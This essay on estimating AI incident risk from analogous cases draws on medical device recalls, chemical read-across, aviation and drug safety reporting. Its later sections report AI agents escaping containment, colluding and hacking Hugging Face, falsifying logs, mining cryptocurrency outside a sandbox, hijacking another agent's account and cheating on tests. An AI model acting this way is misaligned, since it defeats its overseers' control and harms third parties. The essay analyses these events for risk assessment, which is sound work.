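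*Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023) covers 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, manufacturers had recalled 11.4 percent of them in the two most serious recall classes. Each device was cleared on the basis of its similarity to earlier devices, called predicates. If a device's predicates had three or more ongoing recalls, its probability of recall was 9.3 percentage points higher than if they had none (95 percent confidence interval 2.8 to 15.8 points).

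This warning sign is real, but only 0.8 percent of the devices, about 280, had such predicates. If manufacturers recalled a fifth of those, that would be 56 of the 4,007 recalled devices, so a regulator who watched only for this sign would miss nearly all the recalled devices.

The link is stronger for the most dangerous faults. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) found that devices cleared on the basis of a predicate with a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have a Class I recall themselves. Even so, most devices with such a predicate probably never had a Class I recall. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* puts the probability of a Class I recall within nine years at 0.9 percent for 510(k) devices. If the matched devices had that probability, the probability for devices with a recalled predicate would be about 6 percent.

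Not everyone accepts recalls as a measure of danger. Schmitt (2023), in *Expert*, quotes Eric Henry, a regulatory adviser at the law firm King & Spalding, who points out that companies often correct their products and that these corrections count as recalls. Henry would worry only about Class I recalls. A predicate's fault may also have been fixed before the new device copied its design.

### What predicted a recall

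Zhalechian and colleagues built a model to predict recalls from what the FDA knows when a company applies. They used data on 31,904 devices, 3,293 of which manufacturers later recalled. The table compares the predicates of the recalled devices with those of the other devices.

| Average for each new device | Not recalled | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Class II recalls of its predicates | 0.39 | 1.22 |
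| Age of its newest predicate | 3.9 years | 3.3 years |
| Share of predicates from another medical specialty | 7.7% | 7.0% |
| Share of predicates with another product code | 19.4% | 21.0% |

Recalls of a new device's predicates, especially recent recalls, were among the most useful predictors. A newer predicate slightly raised the predicted risk, perhaps because doctors had not yet used it long enough to expose its faults. How well the new device matched its predicates by specialty or product code was not among the 15 most important predictors. *JAMA article says three recalls for predicate devices drives recalls* (McCarty, 2023) reports that Everhart and colleagues similarly found no discernible association between recalls and technological differences from the predicate.

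Similarity may still matter. The categories are broad, as Zhalechian and colleagues note, and can hide the differences in design that cause failures. The FDA also rejects devices that it considers too different from their predicates, so the data contain few very poor matches. Still, among devices that have passed that check, the predicate's record of failure is more informative than a slightly closer match. An insurer comparing four chatbots with its own would learn more from how often each has failed than from small differences in their similarity scores.

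Zhalechian and colleagues tested the model on devices they had kept out of its training, and it had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76. This means that, given one device that its manufacturer later recalled and one that was not recalled, the model rates the recalled device as riskier 76 percent of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

This is useful for deciding which applications deserve a closer look, but it does not show that the model's probabilities are correct. Halving every probability would leave the AUC unchanged, because the ranking would stay the same. Zhalechian and colleagues also split the devices at random instead of by date, so the model could learn from devices cleared after the ones it was tested on. They did this because recalls were rare and fluctuated from year to year. The model might do worse for a regulator, who could train it only on past devices. The data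 also leave out the roughly 5 percent of applications that the FDA rejects.

*A Deep Learning Approach for Predicting FDA's 510(k) Medical Device Recalls* traced the predicates of 45,398 devices, the predicates of those predicates, and so on. It predicted recalls earlier and more accurately than existing methods, which is further evidence that the history of similar products is useful for prediction.

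The choice of comparison group can matter as much as the model. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found that manufacturers had recalled 6.2 percent of the plastic surgery devices cleared between 2008 and 2023. Everhart and colleagues found a rate of 11.4 percent for 510(k) devices in general, although the two studies cover different years. A plastic surgery company that used the general rate could nearly double its estimate, which is an example of the reference class problem.

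Comparisons between groups can also mislead about causes. According to *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, devices that go through the FDA's stricter approval process have a 32.0 percent chance of recall within nine years, compared with 12.6 percent for 510(k) devices. The stricter process handles the riskiest devices, so the gap presumably doesn't mean that strict testing makes devices worse. Chatbots with human review could likewise have more incidents per conversation than other chatbots if companies mainly add review where mistakes do the most damage.

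Even among high-risk medical devices, failures are hard to predict reliably. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the last decade had serious recalls, and that no major characteristic was consistently associated with those recalls.

### Medical devices that use AI

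For AI-enabled medical devices, unlike most kinds of AI system, researchers have a list of successes as well as failures, because the FDA publishes the names of the devices it authorises. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 of these devices to recall records in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, many more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general.

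The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, and 5.9 times as high for devices made by publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure may lead these companies to launch too early. Another possible explanation is that publicly traded companies sell to more hospitals, so faults in their devices have more chances to appear. The study does not adjust for how much doctors used each device.

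Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, tried to estimate probabilities from 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled. The table gives some of their estimates for a common profile, a radiology device that combines software with hardware and comes from a North American company.

| Clinical study | Reported problem | Chance of a recall within a year | 95% range |
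|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | 3.7% | 1.2 to 12.7% |
| No | None | 4.9% | 1.6 to 16.8% |
| No | Problem with use, in European safety notices | 48.8% | 9.8 to 98.3% |

A hospital can learn almost nothing from a range of 10 to 98 percent, even though the range comes from a complete list of devices and a careful statistical method. Forty-three recalled devices are too few to estimate the effects of more than 30 characteristics. The difference between the first two rows is also uncertain, because their ranges overlap almost completely.

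The high figure in the last row may be partly circular. Manufacturers issue safety notices to announce corrective action, and Ren and colleagues counted any notice published by August 2024. Some of the notices may concern the same problem that led to the recall, or may have appeared after it. A hospital deciding whether to buy a new device would not have those notices.

AI devices also fail for different reasons from most of the devices they are cleared against. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) compares the causes of recalls that manufacturers reported. Software design accounted for 42 percent of recalls of AI devices but only 7 percent of recalls of other 510(k) devices. For devices with software-related recalls or names, the figure was 32 percent. Other software-related devices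 are therefore much better analogs for an AI device than medical devices in general, at least for finding out what could go wrong.

Many AI devices have predicates without AI. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) traced AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 and found that more than a third had a first-generation predicate without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain of predicates. For devices cleared in 2024, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 141 different main predicates, 50 of them without AI.

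Small changes can add up over such a chain. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes how repeated clearances can move a technology away from its origins, because each device needs to resemble only the one before it. If every new device kept 95 percent of its predicate's relevant features, the tenth would share only about 60 percent with the original. The original's safety would then be weak evidence that the tenth device was safe, even if every comparison had been reasonable.

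One recent tool appears to predict recalls of AI devices very well. *PROACTIVE-AI* (Grasel, Gorre and El Naqa, 2026) describes a model trained on 1,302 devices, only 59 of which had been recalled. The model reached an AUC of 0.96 on devices kept out of training, far above the 0.76 for 510(k) devices in general.

The likely explanation is how Grasel and colleagues prepared the data. They took the recalled devices from one dataset and the others from another with different columns, then used a language model to fill in missing entries, mostly for the recalled devices. The prediction model could have learned to detect the filled-in entries, which would separate the groups almost perfectly without measuring anything about safety. A team that combined AI incidents from a repository with successful systems from a product website could easily make the same mistake.

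### Chemicals and the limits of a prediction

Toxicologists use a version of the method called read-across. To predict whether an untested substance will irritate the skin, they look at test results for substances with similar molecules. European chemicals law lets companies use read-across instead of some animal tests if they can justify the comparison.

Software can describe a molecule as a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it contains a ring of carbon atoms. A common measure of similarity between two molecules divides the number of features they share by the number that at least one of them has. If 40 features appear in at least one of the molecules and 30 of those appear in both, the similarity is 0.75.

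A structural match can be badly misleading. Sodium acetate is a food additive, while sodium fluoroacetate, which has a fluorine atom in place of one hydrogen atom, is a deadly poison used to kill pests. The body turns fluoroacetate into a compound that blocks the process by which cells get energy, and a list of structural features does not show this. Toxicologists therefore want an explanation of why two substances should act the same way, as well as a high similarity score.

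The OECD's principles for validating models that predict toxicity from chemical structure require a defined applicability domain, the range of cases for which a method has enough evidence to make a prediction. An analyst might decide, for example, to make a prediction only if at least five tested substances have a similarity above 0.7 to the new one. If a substance had only two such neighbours, the analyst would make no prediction, and somebody would have to test it. A stricter limit usually makes the remaining predictions more accurate but leaves more substances without one.

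The insurer could adopt the same rule and estimate a rate only if it found enough chatbots with the same task, similar safeguards and known use. RiskLens, by contrast, shows five incidents however poor the matches are.

Luechtefeld, Marsh and colleagues (2018) tested automated read-across on nine health hazards, using a database of company submissions to the European Chemicals Agency. They hid some substances' known results and predicted them from the rest. A simple version, restricted to suitable substances, had a balanced accuracy of 70 to 80 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hazardous substances and the share of harmless substances that the method classifies correctly. A version that also used data on other hazards reached 80 to 95 percent without the restriction. For comparison, repeating the same animal test gave the same result 78 to 96 percent of the time.

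These are the best results for similarity-based prediction in any of the fields covered here, but they probably overstate its accuracy. Large databases contain many families of near-identical substances, so a hidden substance often has close matches among the visible ones, while a new chemical may have none. Companies can also use read-across to fill in their own files, in which case the software may partly be reproducing their guesses.

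A method with high balanced accuracy can also be wrong in most of its positive predictions. Suppose 5 percent of substances are hazardous and the method classifies 80 percent of each group correctly. Out of 1,000 substances, it would flag 40 of the 50 hazardous ones and 190 of the 950 harmless ones, so only 17 percent of its warnings would be correct. Serious AI incidents occur in far fewer than 5 percent of conversations, so this problem is much worse for the insurer.

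### Voluntary reports in aviation

Aviation, which people often hold up as the model for AI incident reporting, does not calculate accident rates from voluntary reports. US pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential accounts of things that went wrong to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA warns users of the data that they cannot infer how common a problem is from the number of reports about it. The count shows only that the problem happened at least that often, assuming the reports are accurate and describe separate events.

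People's willingness to report also varies. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites a study of US commercial aviation in which accidents helped to predict how many voluntary reports people sent later, so a change in the number of reports can be a reaction to a recent accident. It also cites interviews with pilots in Greece, who gave fear of blame, stigma and damage to their careers as reasons for not reporting. These fears probably differ between airlines and countries, so differences in their report counts would partly reflect how safe people felt about reporting.

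Even serious accidents do not always produce a detailed public record. Only 57 percent of the 269 commercial accidents between 2018 and 2023 led to a published final report. An analyst studying causes would have to rely on those reports, which come disproportionately from countries with well-funded investigators.

Press coverage is an even less stable source. Between 1996 and 2017, news attention per fatal aviation accident rose while fatal accidents became less frequent, according to research cited in the same paper. Someone judging the danger by the amount of news could have concluded that flying was becoming more dangerous. Because aviation has good independent records, researchers can observe this bias directly there, but they can only suspect it in AI repositories built from news.

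Researchers measure the risk of flying by combining records of fatal accidents, which are hard to hide, with separate figures for the number of passengers. Voluntary reports are instead used to identify specific hazards. For example, a single report of a confusing runway sign can be enough reason to replace the sign.

### Side effects of medicines

Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers. The FDA warns that its database of these reports cannot show how often a side effect occurs, because many cases go unreported and a report does not prove that the drug was responsible. The database also does not record how many people took the drug.

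Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of drug side effects reported with the number found by more thorough methods. In the median study, 94 percent of side effects had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 percent. To estimate the actual number of side effects, an analyst would have to multiply the reports by about 17 in the median case, and by anything from 6 to 50 within the middle half of the studies. Reporting was this low even though doctors know about the reporting system and many have a professional duty to use it.

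Regulators still learn a lot from such incomplete records through disproportionality analysis, in which they look for side effects that make up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. The insurer could try this on incident records. Suppose a repository holds 30 incidents with insurance chatbots, 15 of which involve costly wrong advice, and 200 incidents with other chatbots, 20 of which do. The shares are 50 and 10 percent, and their ratio, called the proportional reporting ratio, is 5.

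A high ratio is a reason to investigate. It could mean that insurance chatbots give costly advice unusually often, but it could also mean that they rarely fail in other ways, or that journalists are especially interested in insurance. Drug regulators use voluntary reports to discover a possible harm, then estimate how often it occurs from clinical trials or health records, which show how many people took the drug and how many of them had no side effect.

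### When the method works

Comparing these fields suggests some conditions under which estimation from similar cases succeeds, and AI meets few of them. The comparison is not a controlled test, because the fields differ in many ways at once.

The clearest requirement for estimating from similar cases is a record of the cases in which nothing went wrong. The FDA lists every device it clears, and chemical databases include substances that turned out to be harmless, so researchers can check their predictions. Voluntary reporting systems for aviation and drugs lack such records, and the agencies that run them tell users not to calculate rates from the reports. Most AI incident repositories lack them too. AI-enabled medical devices and driverless cars are exceptions, because public records also cover the devices that caused no trouble and the miles driven without incident.

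A method also needs data on many failures to give precise estimates. Zhalechian and colleagues had 3,293 recalled devices and could measure their model's AUC to within about 0.02. Ren and colleagues had only 43, and for some devices their range covered almost every possible answer. AI repositories hold thousands of incidents, but the insurer's wider search found only 12 that resembled its own case. A few similar cases can help a forecaster choose between a small number of possible outcomes, as in Green and Armstrong's experiment, but they aren't enough to estimate a rate precisely.

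Similar cases have to share whatever causes the failures. A close match on the wrong features can be worse than no match, as fluoroacetate shows. For some AI failures, the mechanism is fairly clear. A chatbot that answers from an outdated policy document will give outdated answers whichever model it uses, so another company's experience with that fault is relevant to the insurer. For many other failures, the repository does not record the cause, and an analyst has to rely on labels such as "insurance" or "language model", which are probably no more informative than the FDA's product codes.

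The past also has to resemble the future. Sodium acetate has the same effect on the body today as it did 50 years ago, so an old test is still good evidence. Medical hardware changes more slowly than software, but a long chain of predicates can still weaken the comparison. Grasel and colleagues point out that an AI model cleared in 2020 to read chest X-rays could, unchanged, give quite different results in 2025 because the patients and equipment are different. Companies also replace the models behind their chatbots, so even the insurer's closest analog may be out of date.

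## Systems with no close precedent

Suppose the insurer's chatbot has answered questions about policies for two years, and the company now wants it to approve and pay small claims by itself. The risk officer searches the repositories and finds no incident involving a chatbot that does this. Older incidents may still help her, depending on what is new about the plan.

| What is new | Example | What past incidents can still show | What they cannot show |
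|---|---|---|---|
| The setting | A hospital uses the insurer's chatbot to answer patients' questions about medicines | How the chatbot goes wrong, for instance by relying on outdated documents | How often a wrong answer injures a patient |
| The capability | The insurer's chatbot starts to pay claims | What wrong payments cost and how fraudsters try to obtain them | How often the chatbot will pay wrongly |
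| The failure mechanism | Separate chatbots start passing each other false information | How much damage a similar outcome did when something else caused it | That the mechanism exists |

When a known system moves to a new setting, part of the old estimate may still apply. In the insurer's pricing example, one in 10,000 relevant conversations produced a wrong answer and 5 percent of those answers led to a loss, so 5 in every million relevant conversations led to a loss. If the chatbot makes errors at the same rate in a hospital but 20 percent of them harm a patient, 20 per million conversations will lead to harm. The hospital can reuse the error rate but needs its own estimate of how often errors harm patients. Patients also ask different questions, so even the error rate may change.

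For a new capability, the best analogs may not involve AI. The insurer's clerks already pay claims, and its files show how many they paid and how many they got wrong. Like other past losses, the clerks' errors are a better guide to the cost of a chatbot's mistakes than to their frequency, because a chatbot makes different mistakes from a clerk and can repeat one a thousand times overnight.

The hardest case is a failure mechanism that no past incident has recorded, since nobody can search for something they haven't thought of. A similarity score doesn't reveal it either. RiskLens still performed well on later products, as judged by GPT-4o, but it lists five incidents no matter how unfamiliar the product is.

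### What an empty search shows

Finding no incident is weak evidence of safety. Perhaps few people have used such a system, or failures happened and never reached the repository. Statisticians have a simple formula for how much an empty record can rule out. If each use fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of no failure in $n$ uses is $(1-p)^n$. That chance drops to 5 percent when $p$ is about $3/n$, so $3/n$ is the 95 percent upper bound on the rate. If only a share $r$ of incidents reaches the repository, the bound becomes

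$$\text{upper bound} \approx \frac{3}{n \times r}$$

Suppose similar chatbots have held 10 million conversations and the repository contains no incident of the kind the insurer fears. If every incident were reported, the upper bound on the incident rate would be 0.3 per million conversations. If only 5 percent are reported, the 10 million conversations count as only 500,000 fully reported ones, and the bound rises to 6 per million. Over the insurer's one million conversations a year, a rate of 0.3 per million gives a 26 percent chance of at least one incident. A rate of 6 per million gives a 99.8 percent chance, so at 5 percent reporting, finding no incidents in the repository does not rule out a rate that makes one almost certain.

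These are upper bounds, and the true rate could be far lower. To get an estimate from a search that found no incidents, the risk officer needs a prior, and the estimate will depend mostly on that prior. Two common choices for someone who knows very little are to treat all rates as equally plausible or to give somewhat more weight to low ones. With 5 percent reporting, the first prior gives the insurer a 67 percent chance of an incident in the year, and the second gives 42 percent.

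An empty search is informative when similar systems have been used very heavily. To bring the worst case down to a 1 percent chance in a million conversations, at the same reporting rate, similar chatbots would need to have held 6 billion conversations without a recorded incident. The newest systems are the most likely to produce an empty search, but the result is least informative for them because they have been used so little. For a chatbot that pays claims, $n$ may be close to zero because hardly anyone has launched one, and the formula then gives no useful bound.

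The formula also assumes that uses are independent. If all 10 million conversations ran on one model, an update could make thousands of them fail on the same day, and the clean record from before the update would be weak evidence of how the updated model behaves.

### Estimating the chance of a new kind of incident

The risk officer can also use past records to estimate the chance that the next incident will be of a kind nobody has recorded. The Good-Turing estimate, developed by I. J. Good and Alan Turing, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of recorded incidents. If a repository holds 200 chatbot incidents and 30 of them are each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next is of a new kind is about 30/200, or 15 percent.

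The reason is clearer if we imagine that the 200 records arrived in random order. The last record was the first of its kind only if no other record in the collection is of that kind, which is true of 30 of the 200. The last record therefore had a 15% chance of being a new kind, and the next record should have about the same chance.

At 15 percent per incident, there is an 80 percent chance that at least one of the next ten incidents will be of a new kind, so a company that prepares only for the failures on its list will probably face one that isn't on it fairly soon. The chance of a new kind of incident in a given year also depends on how often incidents occur, which is uncertain because exposure and reporting are uncertain. If chatbots cause 3 incidents per million conversations, new kinds account for 0.45 per million, and the insurer has a 36 percent chance of at least one in a year. If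 they cause 0.3 per million, the chance is 4 percent.

The estimate also depends on how finely the analyst divides incidents into kinds. If she treats wrong advice about floods and wrong advice about refunds as different kinds, many kinds will have only one incident. If she merges these and similar kinds so that 20 of the 30 single cases join larger groups, the estimate falls to 5 percent, even though nothing in the world has changed. If she sorts everything into a few broad domains, no domain will have just one incident and the estimate will be zero. Before counting, she should choose a level of detail at which two incidents of the same kind would call for the same precaution.

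Duplicate records distort the estimate too. The OECD's monitor, AIM, has at least three records of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* and *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears*. An analyst who counted records would find three incidents of this kind instead of one. Duplicates hide kinds of incident that have happened only once, which makes new kinds look less likely.

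A change in technology causes a larger error, because the method assumes that the next incident comes from the same source as the previous 200. Suppose all 200 involved chatbots that could only talk, and companies then start using agents that can spend money. If agents cause a third of the next incidents, and 60 percent of those are of kinds that a chatbot could not produce, the chance of a new kind is 30 percent, double the estimate. An analyst could not have learned this from the 200 records, but can at least check for drift by calculating the share of each quarter's incidents that were the first of their kind. If that share is rising, the estimate is probably too low.

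### What was on record before the Hugging Face break-in

The Hugging Face incident can be used to test these methods on an event that came as a surprise. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found ways to communicate and to reach the internet, and some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the attack lasted six days and that a wider group of about 1,200 agents exchanged messages.

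A risk officer at an AI company who had searched the public records on 1 July 2026, before running a similar test, could have found some relevant cases. One appears in the OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), which dates from March. Researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba discovered that ROME, an agent they were training, was using their computers to mine cryptocurrency, which nobody had asked it to do. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that this happened outside the bounds of the intended sandbox.

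The AI Incident Database (AIID) had a case from November 2025, listed under *AI agent systems*, in which a state-linked group reportedly used an AI agent to automate most of a spying campaign. The AIID's editors created the Hugging Face record on 22 July, so records with lower numbers are probably older. The database lists a few of these older records under *AI agent system developers*, including one about an agent that reportedly tried to delete a Meta director's emails despite commands to stop.

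*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a more focused collection from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, contains 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents, mostly Anthropic's, and 2 from anonymous companies. METR warned that it could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had failed to notice or report.

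The closest precedents for July were recent events at OpenAI, which the public repositories did not include. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. Other episodes came out only in September, when the press learned that the big developers were investigating tens of thousands of them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a report that OpenAI's agents got around a filter on a United Nations website between April and June.

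### Reports of scheming from social media

Researchers had also been looking for warnings outside the press. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, April 2026) reported a search of the social network X for signs of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. People often post screenshots when an AI system does something alarming. The researchers collected 3.4 million posts that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting misbehaviour or shock, and included an image or a link to a chat.

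A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 on how strong the evidence was, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. 895 posts scored at least 5, and merging those about the same event left 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Some involved agents that ignored instructions without hiding anything. On a test set of 52 posts, the model agreed with the consensus of two experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other.

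These reports are useful for finding out what can happen. Shaffer Shane and colleagues treat each credible case as proof that a behaviour can occur in ordinary use, and some of the behaviours had previously been seen mainly in laboratory experiments. In one case, an agent that had lost access to a messaging service took over another agent's account to keep posting. The AIID had only a small fraction of the 698 cases. But the evidence for individual cases is often thin. About three quarters received the lowest qualifying score, only one scored 8, and none scored 9.

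The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold, which is some evidence that the rise wasn't just due to people talking about scheming more. The rise is not evidence of a higher rate per use, because several popular new agents came out during those months. If people used agents about five times as much by March, the rate per use stayed the same. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say they lack the total number of interactions and cannot estimate how prone a model is to scheme.

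The study also left out events that took place in experiments. A rule like that makes sense for measuring ordinary use, but it could have excluded the Hugging Face incident, which began as a test and harmed a real company.

### Whether a search would have found a warning

The answer depends on how the officer searched. The judgements below are rough and assume she could search METR's cases and the social media reports as she would any repository.

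| Record | Search by product | Search by use | Search by mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME's cryptocurrency mining | No | Perhaps, as AI research | Yes |
| Spying campaign with an AI agent | No | Yes, as hacking with AI | No, because people directed it |
| METR's 44 cases | Some OpenAI models | Some tests | Yes |
| Reports from X | Some OpenAI models | Rarely | Yes |

Searching for agents that exceed their limits during training or testing would have worked best. A search by product would have done badly because the model behind most of the attack was internal and had no public record, and "OpenAI" would have returned a long list of unrelated ChatGPT stories. A search by use would have found criminals and spies who hacked with AI, and an officer planning a test could reasonably have set those cases aside.

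Even a good search could have missed a case that was already public. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* (2026) concerns a test in which Anthropic told an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to get out of a closed environment and contact a researcher. The model did both, then posted details of how it got out on public websites without being asked. Anthropic disclosed the episode on 7 April, but the database's editors didn't create the record until 30 July, after the Hugging Face incident.

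Software doesn't reliably group such cases either. For that record, the AIID's text-similarity feature suggests hackers defeating Apple's face recognition in 2017, an unbalanced computer game from 2016 and a biased text classifier from 2017. AIM's automatic explanation for including ROME describes a wrongful-death lawsuit, deleted emails and AI toys, and never mentions ROME. The entry's title and summary are correct, so searching them would still have found it.

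The officer could not have estimated a probability from any of this. METR chose the cases from its own tests because they were interesting, out of more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating, and neither AIM nor the AIID records how many tests passed without trouble. If she had known that one test run in 10,000 ended with an agent outside its limits, she would have calculated that 1,200 independent runs had an 11 percent chance of producing at least one such event, a 0.7 percent chance of two or more, and effectively no chance of 700. But the runs were not independent, because agents shared what they found, and once one had succeeded, others could follow. Rates from single-agent cases might have given her a fair idea of whether something would go wrong, but no idea of how large it could get.

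People much closer to the event were surprised by its size. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) describes joining the independent investigation expecting to find that a few agents had escaped separately. Cotra had not expected the scale, the amount of communication, the agents' willingness to sacrifice their own tasks for the group, or their attempts to falsify their own logs. Six months earlier, a typical public case had involved one agent altering a test or reading an answer file.

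Anyone who already knows the outcome will find it easier to pick ROME out of thousands of records and to describe the mechanism in words that retrieve it. On 1 July, the same records suggested many other possible disasters, such as agents deleting company databases or draining cryptocurrency accounts, and an officer could not have prepared equally for all of them. A fair test would also count the warnings that looked just as relevant but were not followed by an incident.

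The AIID has since added several close analogs, including three tests at Anthropic and one at Meta in which models broke into real companies' systems. All have higher numbers than the Hugging Face record. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026), the page for the break-in, shows only one similar incident suggested by editors, and it is from September. Anyone repeating this check should filter by the date a record was created, because the incident date would wrongly place the Mythos Preview record in April. A better check still would be to give a copy of the database from June to a language model trained only on earlier text, and ask it to rank the dangers of the planned test.

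### Estimating without a close analog

Searching by mechanism worked best for the Hugging Face incident, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* provides a structure for such a search. It divides causes into system factors, such as training data and built-in instructions; contextual factors, such as the task and the tools an agent can use; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. For the chatbot that pays claims, the insurer could look for any agent that had more access than its task required, whether it handled claims, emails or computer code.

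Public records seldom establish the mechanism that caused an incident, and even the developer may not know it. When an update made ChatGPT's model excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause this. A plausible mechanism is enough reason for an officer listing dangers to check her own system for it, but she can't count incidents by mechanism until companies share more information.

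She could instead split the new system into familiar parts and estimate each one. Suppose the chatbot misjudges one claim in 1,000, an automatic check misses one bad payment in 50, and the insurer fails to recover half of the money it pays out wrongly. Multiplying these gives one unrecovered payment in 100,000 claims. But the parts can fail together, because a confusing document that misleads the chatbot may also mislead the check. If the check misses half of the chatbot's mistakes, the figure is one in 4,000, 25 times as high. The Hugging Face incident also had familiar parts. Models had cheated on tests for a decade, and developers were deliberately training agents to work in groups.

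Splitting is still useful if the officer treats the product of the parts' failure probabilities as the optimistic end of a range. The chance that every part fails can't be higher than the chance that the most reliable one fails, so the upper limit here is one in 1,000, provided that her estimates for the parts are right and she has thought of every route to a bad payment. She can then test the parts together to see where in the range the system lies.

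Another option is to keep the distant analogs and widen the estimate. The officer's earlier distribution for the chatbot, Gamma(2, 1.5), had an average of 1.3 incidents per million conversations and a 90 percent range of 0.24 to 3.2. A wider distribution, Gamma(0.5, 0.375), has the same average but a 90 percent range of about 0.005 to 5.1. New evidence also changes the wider distribution more. After three incidents in a million conversations, its average rises to 2.5, compared with 2.0 for the narrower one.

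Widening the distribution lowers the chance of at least one incident in the first year from 64 to 48 percent, because it puts more weight on rates near zero. An officer who widened her estimate out of caution would therefore get a more reassuring number, so she should also look at the top of the range. She also has no obvious way to decide how much to widen. Where several systems have known incident rates, as with driverless cars, she could predict each rate from the others and see how quickly the errors grow with distance. Nobody has such data for chatbots. Toxicologists face the same problem and refuse to predict beyond a set distance.

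Tests and expert judgement need no analog. If staff check 20,000 conversations and find no serious error, the upper bound on the rate of serious errors is 150 per million, since they would catch nearly every error in the trial. This bound is much looser than the 6 per million from 10 million poorly reported conversations, but it applies to the right chatbot. Models may behave differently when they detect a test, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out, and in July a test caused the damage. Testing is still worthwhile, and the insurer can run its trial with imaginary money and treat a clean result as weaker evidence than the formula implies.

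Experts came close to anticipating the July incident. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four leading developers gave METR access to their best internal models and to private information about how they monitored them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and expected these to become harder to stop within months. It gave no probability. The companies could withdraw from the exercise without anyone disclosing it, and METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims it considered neither well supported nor important. Still, experts with inside access can identify a possible failure before any incident repository has an example, which is valuable even when they can't say how likely the failure is.

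Finally, the officer can decline to give a number, as Mengesha and colleagues do when the range is too wide. If her managers object that they have to decide anyway, and that without a number they will act as if the risk were zero, she can work out how high the rate would have to be to change the decision. Suppose paying claims by chatbot saves $200,000 a year over a million conversations, and a serious error costs $50,000. The project loses money if there are more than 4 serious errors per million conversations. The empty search could not rule out rates of up to 6 per million, so staff would have to check 750,000 conversations without finding a serious error to bring the bound down to 4. If the insurer caps payments so that an error costs at most $5,000, the limit rises to 40 errors per million, and checking 75,000 conversations without finding one would be enough.
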